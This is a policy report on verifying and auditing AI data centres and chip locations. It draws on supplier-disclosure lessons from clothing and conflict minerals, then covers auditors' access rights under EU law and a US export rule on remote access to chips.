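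The same bias appears if the outsiders found sites by reading the company's announcements, since that makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. It also limits how much we can learn by comparing two outside lists. Epoch and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data, both use satellite images, so both will tend to miss a site that looks like a warehouse. They disagree even about the biggest sites. Epoch finds that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the first to reach a gigawatt, and SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*. Reports from staff would make a better second list, because whether an electrician knows about a site has little to do with whether it can be identified in satellite images.

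Matching errors raise the estimate instead. If the auditor failed to recognise 4 of the 40 common sites because they had different names on the two lists, the overlap would be 36 and the estimate 83. This is another reason to give sites permanent identifiers, since without them an auditor could mistake record-keeping errors for evidence of hidden data centres.

### Finding a site that a government wants to hide

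A state that broke an international agreement on AI could do more to hide a data centre than any company, because it could keep permits secret, supply power from its own plants and jail people who talk. Two long studies describe how other states might still detect such a site.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would establish where all AI chips are at one point in time, either from declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories that make them. Security cameras or technology on the chips would then confirm that the chips stay there. Physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Location checks on the chips would be less intrusive, but they probably need better protection against tampering first.

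They prefer chips for several reasons. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, while the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a state could use scattered groups of perhaps 5,000 chips instead of a single large building. Going by the example above, each site would need about 8 megawatts, well below the size that Epoch tracks best.

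Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, split the problem differently. States would have to show that their declared computing complies with the rules, that they have accounted for all use of the data centres everyone knows about, and that they have no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The study proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips;
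- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues do not include satellite images in their six layers, but treat them, along with other public information, as a less robust supplement. The first three layers are hard to use at an undeclared site, because an inspector cannot attach a sensor to a chip without knowing where it is. They help if every chip gets its device before it leaves the factory, or if inspectors find that chips are missing from the declared sites. The last three can lead directly to an unknown building. A technician who has worked there may reveal it in an interview, even unintentionally, if the answers contradict a colleague's.

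Both studies are cautiously optimistic. Scher and Thiergart consider it likely that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they have substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. But they say most of the methods they describe first need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but those answers have yet to be tested in a working system. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until the research makes substantial progress. Until then, verification would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, whose effectiveness they call unclear. The study by Baker and colleagues is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

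Any plan to track chips has to start by counting those already in use, and that count could miss some. When Epoch launched its database, manufacturers had delivered chips with the computing capacity of roughly 15 million H100s. If the first count missed 1% of that capacity, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s would be outside the system, enough for 30 hidden sites with the equivalent of 5,000 H100s each. Cameras that record chips leaving declared sites would not detect these chips, because they were never at those sites.

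## What have published supplier lists achieved in clothing and minerals?

Companies in two other industries, clothing and minerals, have spent years trying to identify their suppliers. Some clothing brands have published lists of their factories since 2005, and companies traded on US stock markets have had to report the origin of certain minerals since 2014. In both industries, investigators have repeatedly found production at places that were on no list.

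### Brands publish their factories

Clothing brands rarely own the factories that sew their clothes. They place orders with suppliers, mostly in Asia, and for a long time they treated the suppliers' names as a trade secret. Nike and Levi Strauss each published a list of their suppliers' factories in 2005. In 2016 a coalition of unions and human rights groups drew up the Transparency Pledge. A brand that signs it promises to publish each factory's name, address, parent company, type of product and number of workers.

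By 2023 about half of the 250 large brands surveyed by the campaign group Fashion Revolution published lists of their first-tier factories, which do the final sewing. Far fewer named the mills that spin and dye the cloth. The factory lists are more precise than AI developers' lists because they give addresses, and anyone can look the factories up in Open Supply Hub. But most name only the companies that the brand deals with directly, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists have the same limit.

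A published supplier list shows where a brand sends its orders, but the supplier may have the clothes made somewhere else. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. As Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021) recount in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, the major brands whose clothes were being made there claimed that they had placed no orders with those factories. A few months earlier, a fire at the Tazreen factory outside Dhaka had killed more than 100 workers. Goods for a large US retailer were found there, although the retailer had placed the order with an authorised factory. Even an accurate list of the factories that received the retailer's orders would have omitted Tazreen.

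### How often orders go elsewhere

Caro and colleagues measured how often suppliers send orders to unauthorised factories, using data from a middleman in Asia, a company that places orders for brands and supervises production. The middleman has a list of authorised factories, which have passed a building inspection. Its staff also check every order against the buyer's specifications, usually while the factory is still working on it. After Rana Plaza, one of the middleman's divisions began to record during these checks whether the supplier had sent the order to a factory not on the list. The suppliers did not know about the records and faced no penalty, so they kept telling the checker where the order had gone.

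The data cover 32,477 orders that the division delivered between October 2013 and May 2014, from 226 factories to 30 buyers. Suppliers had sent 36.4% of the orders to unauthorised factories without telling the buyer. The factories differed a great deal:

| Sent orders to unauthorised factories | Number of factories | Share of all orders | Share of their orders sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 128 | 35.6% | 0% |
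| Sometimes | 72 | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Always | 26 | 6.4% | 100% |

The 26 factories in the last row would look like ordinary suppliers on a brand's list, but all their orders in the data went to unauthorised factories.

A factory that had subcontracted its previous order was 87% more likely to subcontract the next one. Caro and colleagues suggest that factories subcontract when they have too much work, and consecutive orders usually arrive during the same backlog. Factories were 9% more likely to subcontract an order priced 25% below their usual level for that type of garment. They also subcontracted orders with long lead times more often, perhaps because these are mostly for simple clothes that a small workshop can sew. They were 22% less likely to subcontract orders for well-known brands.

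A simple model based on such factors correctly classified more than 82% of the orders held back for testing. Guessing "authorised" every time would already be right for about 64% of all the orders. For suppliers with no record of past behaviour, the model's accuracy was between 63% and 80%. The lower end is only slightly better than guessing that no factory subcontracts without permission, which would be right for 57% of them. It would therefore help a buyer deciding which suppliers to check first to start by collecting their history.

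The 36.4% covers only one division, which worked mainly for lesser-known North American brands, and the researchers do not generalise from it to the whole industry. They also did not know which workshops received the orders, or whether conditions there were bad. The rate ranged from 54.5% of orders in Vietnam to 0.15% in Bangladesh, or about six of roughly 4,100 orders. Rana Plaza had collapsed months before, and the scrutiny that followed may have made Bangladeshi suppliers more careful.

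The suppliers had no reason to lie, because nobody punished them for their answers. A brand that used the same records to cancel contracts would probably get fewer honest answers. Likewise, a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor, cited by Caro and colleagues, predicts that if a supplier can easily hide its subcontracting, more auditing can lead it to put its effort into hiding the subcontracting instead of stopping it.

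### A disputed count of factories in Bangladesh

In *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015) of New York University's Stern School of Business tried to count every factory in Bangladesh that makes clothes for export, and arrived at more than 7,000. That was 65% more than previous estimates, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the report and the dispute that followed. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly also surveyed two districts of Dhaka in June 2015 and found that 32% of the 479 factories there were informal subcontractors, and that 91% of these subcontractors produced at least partly for export.

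After the Rana Plaza collapse, brands set up two inspection programmes, the Accord and the Alliance. Together they covered only 1,900 of the 7,000 factories, or 27%, according to OnLabor's *From the Runway to the Factory Floor*. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly concluded that the programmes missed most of the workers.

Two other academics, Mark Anner and Jennifer Bair, reached the opposite conclusion in the Center for Global Workers' Rights' *CGWR Critique of Stern Report* (2016). According to a summary of the critique on the website of WSR Network, a labour rights group, more than 70% of Bangladesh's garment workers are in factories covered by the Accord and the Alliance. Including factories inspected under a national programme raises the figure to 89%. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2016) defended its count in an open letter and disputed many of the critics' points. Six more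 scholars then complained of its "failure to engage the criticisms", and the Center replied again.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count factories or workers. The programmes could cover 27% of the factories and 70% of the workers if their factories averaged about six times as many workers as the rest. That is plausible, because the informal subcontractors are mostly small. But the two sides also contradict each other on the share of workers. Lists of data centres can be ambiguous in the same way, since a list might cover 90% of a company's chips but only half of its sites.

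### What the Accord added to publication

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh did much more than publish names. Brands and international trade unions signed it in May 2013, a few weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. Engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published their reports with a repair plan for each factory. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, all the brands in the Accord had to stop doing business with it. The agreement was legally binding, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking it.

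Progress was slow at first. By December 2015 the Accord, the Alliance, the government and the International Labour Organization had carried out 3,425 inspections, but only eight factories had passed their final one. Quartz's *The problem in Bangladesh's garment industry is three times bigger than anyone* took these figures from the disputed New York University report. By the Accord's own count, its factories had completed about 85% of the repairs from the first inspections by 2018, and more than 90% by 2020. These percentages count individual repairs, so a factory that has repaired 49 of 50 faults is 98% finished but still hasn't passed its final inspection.

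The repair figures cannot show what publication achieved by itself, because the same factories also faced inspections, deadlines and the loss of their customers. Comparing brands that publish lists with brands that don't has a similar problem, because brands willing to name their factories may also choose better ones or audit them more often. A fair test would follow similar factories whose names became public at different times but whose supervision was otherwise the same.

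### Why mineral audits concentrate on smelters

Tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold are in most electronic devices, and all four come partly from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Armed groups there make money by taxing miners and traders. In 2010 the US Congress responded with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that otherwise deals mostly with banks. It led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US stock markets, to require a yearly report from companies whose products need these minerals. A company goes through three steps:

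1. It determines whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product that it makes or has others make.
2. It makes a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin.
3. If the minerals may come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be recycled, it tries to trace them to their source and reports what it did.

The law does not forbid buying from an armed group. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds out it has done so only has to report it.

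*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, cites a Congolese official's estimate that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals. It also reports that a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers. Between the mines and the component makers, a limited number of smelters and refiners turn the ore into metal. GAO calls them a "choke point". They are also the last place where the origin is still fairly easy to establish, since metal from different mines looks the same once it has been melted together.

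Auditors check smelters' purchasing and management, and the audit programme publishes a list of smelters that meet its standard. Manufacturers ask their suppliers which smelters they use and compare the answers with that list. The US Government Accountability Office estimates that 79% of the companies that reported in 2023 used data from such a programme.

This saves manufacturers from having to visit thousands of mines, but it gives them limited information about where their minerals come from, because smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive. Some programmes therefore reveal only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries. Others publish one combined list of the countries that their smelters buy from, so a manufacturer learns about as much as a customer who reads "Worldwide" on Anthropic's list. Some smelters have also left the programmes, arguing that the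 US rule does not apply to many of their direct customers.

A smelter audit also depends on documents from further up the supply chain. In the most common system, someone at an approved mine bags the ore and attaches a numbered tag, which stays with the ore until export. Smugglers can get tags for ore from other mines. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the system had allowed ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, to receive tags from approved ones. Inspecting the mines more often would help, but many are remote and dangerous. Between 2017 and 2021 Congolese inspectors reached only about two thirds of the country's small-scale mines.

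The mines around Rubaya produce about 15% of the world's tantalum, and the armed group M23, which Rwanda supports, has occupied them since April 2024. Global Witness' *Africa* (June 2026) describes a year-long investigation into where the ore goes. Rwanda's exports of coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, had more than doubled in three years, and seven companies handled 85% of them. Smugglers said that at least five of the seven bought ore from the occupied area. Middlemen then sold it to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. According to Global Witness, the smelter audits of the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry programme, did not detect the smuggled ore.

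Ericsson replied that the smelters in question complied with the programme's requirements, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains*. That may well be true, in which case a smelter can pass its audit while processing smuggled ore. Two of the other organisations involved denied wrongdoing, and the main tagging scheme said that its system was working. Global Witness, which has campaigned on the subject for years, says only that the ore may have reached brands such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon without their knowledge. Still, a sudden doubling of a country's exports is a warning sign that doesn't depend on the tags.

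AI companies also buy these minerals in their server components. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), the campaigners warn that demand from AI and data centres could make the problem worse.

### What companies found out about their minerals

The reports have not made the origin of the minerals much clearer. GAO analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. After the first inquiry, 63% of companies had a preliminary answer about the origin, up from 49% in 2015. But none of the companies that went on to trace their minerals in detail could rule out the DRC or its neighbours as the source. Of these companies, 62% could not determine whether the minerals came from the region, 33% found that they might have, and 5% gave no clear answer.

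The share of companies that tried to trace their minerals but didn't find the origin fell and then rose again. It was 67% for 2015 (GAO, 2016), 44% for 2020 (GAO) and 53% for 2022, according to the edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* covering that year. The 2022 and 2023 estimates each have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the latest rise could be chance. These figures are no evidence that eight more years of reporting solved the problem.

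One cause is the number of suppliers who have to answer. To rule a country out, a company needs a correct answer about every source. If each of $n$ suppliers gives one with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them do with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, an illustrative value, the chance is 36% for 20 suppliers and less than 1% for 100. Real suppliers are often less reliable. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% reported that some had not replied, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or wrong answers. Suppliers also tend to list the smelters behind everything they sell, including products the company asking never bought.

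Hardly anyone outside the companies checks the reports either. Only seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit in 2023. A court had ruled in 2014 that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". SEC staff then advised that a company needs an audit only if it chooses to call its products conflict free, so companies can avoid the audit by not making that claim. None of the 100 companies in the sample made it.

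Enforcement has been weak as well. Since 2017 SEC staff have said they would not recommend action against companies that leave out the third step. Both the rule and this relief are still in force, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). The number of companies reporting fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers and delistings explain some of the decline, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies may not report because they don't expect to be punished.

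The rule changed how companies buy. Many now ask their suppliers where their minerals come from, and some threaten to drop those that won't cooperate. One company told investors that it had stopped using every smelter that did not meet the audit standard.

### Whether violence fell

GAO also tested whether the rule affected violence by comparing the parts of eastern DRC it was most likely to affect with other parts, from July 2004 to December 2022. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between territories and for changes in mineral prices, rainfall and nearby fighting. Violence did not fall, and in affected territories with gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the average before the law. There was no change in violence in the neighbouring countries.

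Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than tin, tantalum and tungsten. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the US rule doesn't apply. Armed groups therefore seem to have left the mines for the other three minerals to fight over the gold mines. A 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, which GAO cites, found that the law reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that some of the unemployed joined armed groups, which may have made the fighting worse.

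It is hard to say how much of this was due to the reports, because GAO's estimate also includes the effects of a mining ban and of buyers leaving the region. The Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and GAO, like earlier researchers, counted those provinces among the affected areas. GAO also measured effects from July 2010, when Congress passed the law, because companies had begun to react long before the first reports. The SEC objected to some of the findings and methods, but the adjustments that followed did not materially change the results.

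Another study that GAO cites, by Bok Baik and colleagues (2024), comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure, because it examines conflict after companies began to file reports in 2014. Conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. So reporting may have helped where minerals were traceable, and the fighting may have moved to where they were not. None of the experts GAO interviewed expected the rule to bring peace by itself, since armed groups also get money from roadblocks, looting and taxes on households.

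### What carries over to AI computing

A list of data centres only has to show where the computing happens and who is involved, so the failure to trace minerals is a more relevant warning than the failure to reduce violence. Some of the causes of the tracing failure are weaker for AI.

Data centres are much easier to find and visit than workshops or small mines. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 17 megawatts at full load, while a subcontractor in Dhaka needs only a room and some sewing machines. Epoch AI estimates that fewer than 100 sites hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, whereas Bangladesh alone has thousands of garment factories. A small team of inspectors could visit those AI sites in a year. The rest of the capacity is spread out more like the clothing industry, across perhaps hundreds of smaller sites and some rooms in shared buildings.

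The chain of companies behind one site is also short. At Abilene it consists of four main companies, from Lancium to OpenAI. If each has the same 95% chance of answering correctly, all four would do so 81% of the time, compared with 36% for the 20 suppliers above. The advantage shrinks if the list must include every subcontractor that repairs servers or guards the building.

Advanced chips come from a small number of makers, much as ore passes through a small number of smelters. But smelter auditors check where the ore came from, while a register of AI computing has to establish where the chips went, which the maker's sales figures don't show. Chips are at least easier to follow from buyer to buyer than metal is, because each chip can have its own serial number or secret key, whereas nothing in a bar of tin identifies the mine.

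Placing the reporting duty only on customers also carries a risk. The US rule applies to companies that sell finished products, and smelters could withdraw from the audits. If only AI developers had to report, a chip maker or colocation operator could likewise refuse to answer their questions. A law would have to require each of these companies to report directly.

Chips can be moved, and the shift to gold suggests they would go where a register doesn't apply. Malaysia's planned register would cover only chips under US export controls, so a company could stay off it by using other chips. A register that covered only large sites would make small ones more attractive. But moving chips takes more preparation than moving gold, because the new site must have power, cooling and network connections ready, and all of these can leave records.

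Unauthorised subcontracting is also easier in computing than in clothing, because a compute provider can send a customer's requests to another company's servers over the network, while a garment supplier has to truck the cloth to another building. The customer may notice no difference, and an inspector at the listed site would still find the right building, operator and number of chips. Compute providers could have the same motive as the factories in the clothing data, which sent work elsewhere when they had too much. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI computing, and the 36.4% from clothing can't be used to estimate it.

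The middleman in that study discovered the subcontracting because its staff checked each order. Annual visits to the authorised factories would probably have missed it. The equivalent for computing is a record of which site ran each job. An auditor could compare the locations of a sample of jobs with the list. Because the provider keeps those records, the auditor would also need a second source, such as the site's power use during a large training run.

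Publication alone would probably prompt fewer checks for data centres than it does for clothing factories. Garment workers can die if a cracked wall goes unrepaired, so they and their unions have good reason to read a published repair plan and complain if the repairs are not made. A wrong company name on a list of data centres does not endanger the people who work there, so they have less reason to check it.

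The Accord's strongest tool would be the hardest for AI developers to copy. A factory that refused repairs lost all its customers in the Accord at once and could not easily replace them. AI developers, however, compete with each other for scarce computing capacity. If Anthropic had threatened to leave Colossus 1 over an incomplete list of subcontractors, it would have risked losing all its computing capacity there, and SpaceX could probably have found another tenant.

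Suppliers that depend heavily on a developer's business would be easier to persuade. The four that Cape Fear Advisors found to depend most on Anthropic could hardly afford to lose its business, whereas Alphabet could. Similarly, company representatives told GAO that only the largest buyers of minerals have enough purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate. A developer has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when the supplier still needs that contract to raise money for the building. After that, a credible threat would have to come from someone who does not need the chips, such as a government that can refuse a permit or an export licence.

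## What access must an auditor be given?

A developer or government that can demand an audit should ask for only the access needed to check the claim on the disclosure list. An auditor needs to visit a building to confirm that it exists, and to read documents to find out who rents it. Asking for more gives the other side a good reason to refuse, because a company can prove where its servers are without revealing what its customers do.

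### What each claim requires

**Location.** The auditor has to enter the site, compare its coordinates with those on the disclosure list, and see that servers are running there. The colocation operator or the building's owner controls access to the site. In a shared building, tenants usually keep their servers in locked rooms or cages, so the auditor also needs the tenant's permission to reach the machines.

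To identify a site's owner and tenant, the auditor needs the lease, the land records and the ownership records of any holding company. At Abilene, the state's filing for Building 3 lists the tenant as "Not Assigned", but a signed lease would name one. The tenant may have sublet the space, so the auditor should also ask for any subleases.

**Inventory.** A list of serial numbers is the starting point, but a label can be moved to another server, and a server can contain older chips than its label suggests. The auditor therefore needs the right to test machines:

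1. The chips' owner provides the serial number and rack position of every server and chip.
2. The auditor picks some of the servers and compares their labels with the list.
3. Software on each chosen server reads out the serial numbers of its chips.
4. A short computation shows whether the chips are as fast as their type should be.
5. The auditor compares the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.

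Testing a server interrupts the customer's work and could expose the customer's data. The owner may want to clear the server first or have its own staff type the commands while the auditor watches. Both are reasonable if the auditor chooses the server and the owner has no time to swap it for another.

To check a company's list of subcontractors, an auditor needs its contracts, payment ledger and bank statements. The contracts show what each subcontractor does and whether it may hire others. The ledger is better for finding subcontractors missing from the list, because the company decides which contracts to hand over. If the ledger shows monthly payments to a repair firm that isn't on the list, the auditor can ask why. The auditor must check that the ledger matches the bank statements, because the company could delete a line. The ledger covers only firms the company pays directly, so the auditor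 needs the same records from each subcontractor that hires others.

To check how chips are used, an auditor needs customer records, which show who rented the chips, and workload records, which show which chips worked for which account and for how long. As Heim and colleagues argued, an auditor could probably use such data to distinguish training a model from running one without reading the customer's code. If the customer is a reseller, the auditor also needs the reseller's records to identify its customers.

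| Claim | What the auditor needs | Layer that holds it | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Entry to the site and to the tenant's rooms | Building's operator and tenant | Crusoe, Oracle |
| Identity | Leases, subleases, land and ownership records | Landowner, building's owner, tenant | Lancium, Abilene DC 1, LLC, Crusoe, Oracle |
| Inventory | Serial numbers, purchase records, right to test machines | Owner of the chips | Oracle |
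| Subcontractors | Contracts, ledgers, bank statements | Every company that hires another | All of them |
| Use | Customer and workload records | Compute provider, any reseller, AI developer | Oracle, OpenAI |

OpenAI is the company that a regulator of AI would approach first, and it holds only a small part of this.

### Audit rights in European law

Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR requires every contract between a controller and a processor to include a right of audit. The processor must provide all the information needed to show that it meets its duties under Article 28, and must "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections" by the controller or an auditor whom the controller appoints. The duty to contribute matters because an auditor learns little if staff refuse to answer questions. The article sets no frequency, notice period or price. Contracts set these terms. OpenAI's and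 Anthropic's, for example, provide for yearly audits.

This right lets a customer ask where its data are and who can reach them, but doesn't clearly let it count chips. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in an October 2024 opinion that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor readily available, however far down the subcontracting chain. This doesn't cover a landlord that doesn't process the data, because it isn't a sub-processor.

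DORA, the EU law behind the financial firms' register of technology suppliers, goes further. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to include:

- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor;
- the right to copy documents on site if they are critical to the provider's operations;
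- the provider's full cooperation during inspections;
- a guarantee that no other contract or internal policy will hinder these rights in practice.

The last of these means that a provider that signs such a contract with a bank can't keep the bank out by pointing to a confidentiality agreement with someone else, which is a common excuse. But Article 30 also allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other customers, and a provider can easily claim this in a shared data centre. The contract only has to name the regions or countries where the provider works, so a bank may have the right to enter a building whose address isn't in the contract.

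Delegated Regulation 2025/532 extends these rights to subcontractors that support critical or important functions. Before allowing a provider to subcontract such a service, a bank must assess whether the provider can identify and monitor its subcontractors. The subcontractor must grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does. The provider must announce material changes in advance and may make them only if the bank approves or lets the notice period pass without objecting. If the provider goes ahead anyway, the bank can end the contract.

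The European supervisors' draft included an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors. The European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond the powers DORA had given the supervisors. The final regulation, in force since July 2025, does not include the article.

A bank that relied on an AI model to detect fraud would have these rights against the developer and, through the developer, against the cloud company that runs the model. The rights would probably not cover the data centre where the developer trained the model, because the bank buys only the finished service.

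### Pooled audits and certificates

If each of the roughly 3,600 German institutions that file DORA registers sent its own auditors to Microsoft once a year, Microsoft would have about ten visits a day. Customers therefore often use pooled audits, in which several of them appoint one team, agree on its questions and share the cost and the findings. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started for European financial firms, audits large cloud companies in this way. A pooled team can afford specialists that a small bank could not, and a cloud company has more reason to satisfy 40 customers than one. But the team examines only what the members have in common, so it may not inspect a building that matters to just one of them.

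Most customers rely on a certificate or an auditor's report instead of visiting. The two best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's assessment of a cloud company's safeguards, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and decides which services and sites the description covers. The report must cover security, but availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data are optional. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the safeguards were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the safeguards worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

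ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has assessed its risks and has a working system for dealing with them. The certificate is valid for three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits.

A certifier doesn't have to visit every site. For companies with many similar sites, the International Accreditation Forum's usual minimum is the square root of the number of sites at the first audit and 0.6 times the square root at each yearly follow-up, both rounded up. At a company with 40 sites, the certifier would have to visit at least seven in the first year and four in each of the next two. Even if it never visited the same site twice, it could leave 25 sites unvisited after three years. The certifier also chooses only from sites the company has declared, so it wouldn't select an undeclared one.

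A cloud company's SOC 2 audit may not cover security at a data center that another company operates. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the service that a subcontractor, such as a colocation operator, provides, but the accountants don't test the subcontractor's safeguards. The cloud company only lists the safeguards it assumes the subcontractor has. Under the inclusive method, the accountants test the subcontractor too, but this requires its cooperation. A customer who reads a clean carve-out report may therefore know nothing about who guards the building, unless the operator has its own report.

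Neither document is meant to show whether a list of sites is complete, who owns the chips or what they compute. Under the EU's financial rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 allows firms to use certificates and providers' audit reports for critical functions, but not to rely on them alone over time. Firms must keep the right to carry out their own audits and to ask for the certificates or reports to cover more. With a similar right, a compute provider's customers could ask for the next report to compare its site list with its rent and electricity payments. The accountants already have access to the company, so this would cost far less than a separate audit.

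### When one landlord refuses

These rights reach a subcontractor only if it signs. Suppose that a developer's contract allows its auditor into every site, and a flow-down clause obliges the compute provider to get the same right from its own suppliers. The provider rents 40 buildings from 40 landlords, of whom 39 agree. The last refuses because it has promised its other tenants that no strangers will enter. An attempt to visit that building would go like this:

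1. The auditor asks to see the building, and the provider agrees.
2. The landlord turns the auditor away. It has no contract with the developer, so it has broken no promise to the developer.
3. The provider cannot pass on a right that it never obtained. It has broken its own contract with the developer.
4. The developer can claim damages or end the contract, but neither gets the auditor inside.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because leases often allow a tenant to bring visitors into its own rooms, so the auditor could still count the servers. But the auditor couldn't see the landlord's records, including the visitor log and the contracts with the firms that guard the building and repair its cooling. The auditor would also have no access to anyone further down the chain through that landlord.

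Long leases make this worse, because a data centre lease can run for ten years or more, and a landlord who signed in 2024 has no reason to accept a new duty in 2027. For new buildings, the developer can insist that the landlord sign up to the duty before the provider commits to the lease. It can also ask for a direct agreement with the landlord, as banks often do with the main contractors on projects they finance. For buildings already under lease, the list should mark the entry as closed to inspection, so that readers don't assume it has been checked.

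A law can create a right of entry that doesn't depend on the lease. Under DORA, the European supervisors can inspect the premises of the 19 critical technology providers, including the two colocation operators. A provider that refuses risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Outside the EU, the supervisors can inspect only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object.

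### The US rule of November 2026

The United States has tried another approach, which puts pressure on the supply of chips. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, brought *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force. This interim final rule applies while the public can still comment. It targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to import.

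An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

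TPP stands for total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. If $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works with, then

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b.$$

An H100 can do about 495 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned. The limit of twelve million is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of 750. That is about 95 servers, which would need some 1.3 megawatts with cooling and fit into a few rooms. By Epoch AI's estimate, Abilene has more than a thousand times that capacity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts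 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much as the limit without a licence.

Dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because the limit also applies across "linked data centres" that share their work over a network. Suppose, though, that two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 8 million TPP from the same operator, and exceed the limit only when combined. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule does not make clear whether the operator must add the two amounts together. An auditor would need the answer before the visit, for the same reason that they need a rule for what counts as a site.

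#### What happens if a data centre won't answer

An exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to show BIS what it learned. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter then has to clear up the doubt before it ships, or get a licence.

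The words "or cannot" are important because they give Malaysia's colocation operators a reason to collect information that they might never have obtained from their tenants by contract. Until now, operators lost nothing by knowing little about their tenants' users, but under the new rule they could lose their next delivery of chips.

An auditor also needs information about the customer's own customers. If a firm in Singapore rents the chips and trains a model on them for a company in Beijing, the operator may be providing computing for the Beijing company, but its records would show only the Singapore firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. Katten advise operators to prohibit resale to restricted companies and to reserve the rights to audit, suspend and terminate. These are also contract terms, so a reseller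 further down the chain can refuse them, as a landlord can.

The presumption works better against data centres that withhold information than against those that lie. The exporter depends on what the data centre tells it and has a commercial interest in believing it, so a false but complete set of customer records might satisfy the exporter and avoid the presumption. The presumption is also a weaker threat to a data centre that already has all the chips it wants, although the rule imposes a separate duty in that case.

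#### When the use changes later

Suppose a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and a year later rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change as a new transfer inside the country, which needs its permission, even though the chips haven't moved. This applies to whichever company has the chips, even if it had no part in importing them. According to Katten, suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty in writing.

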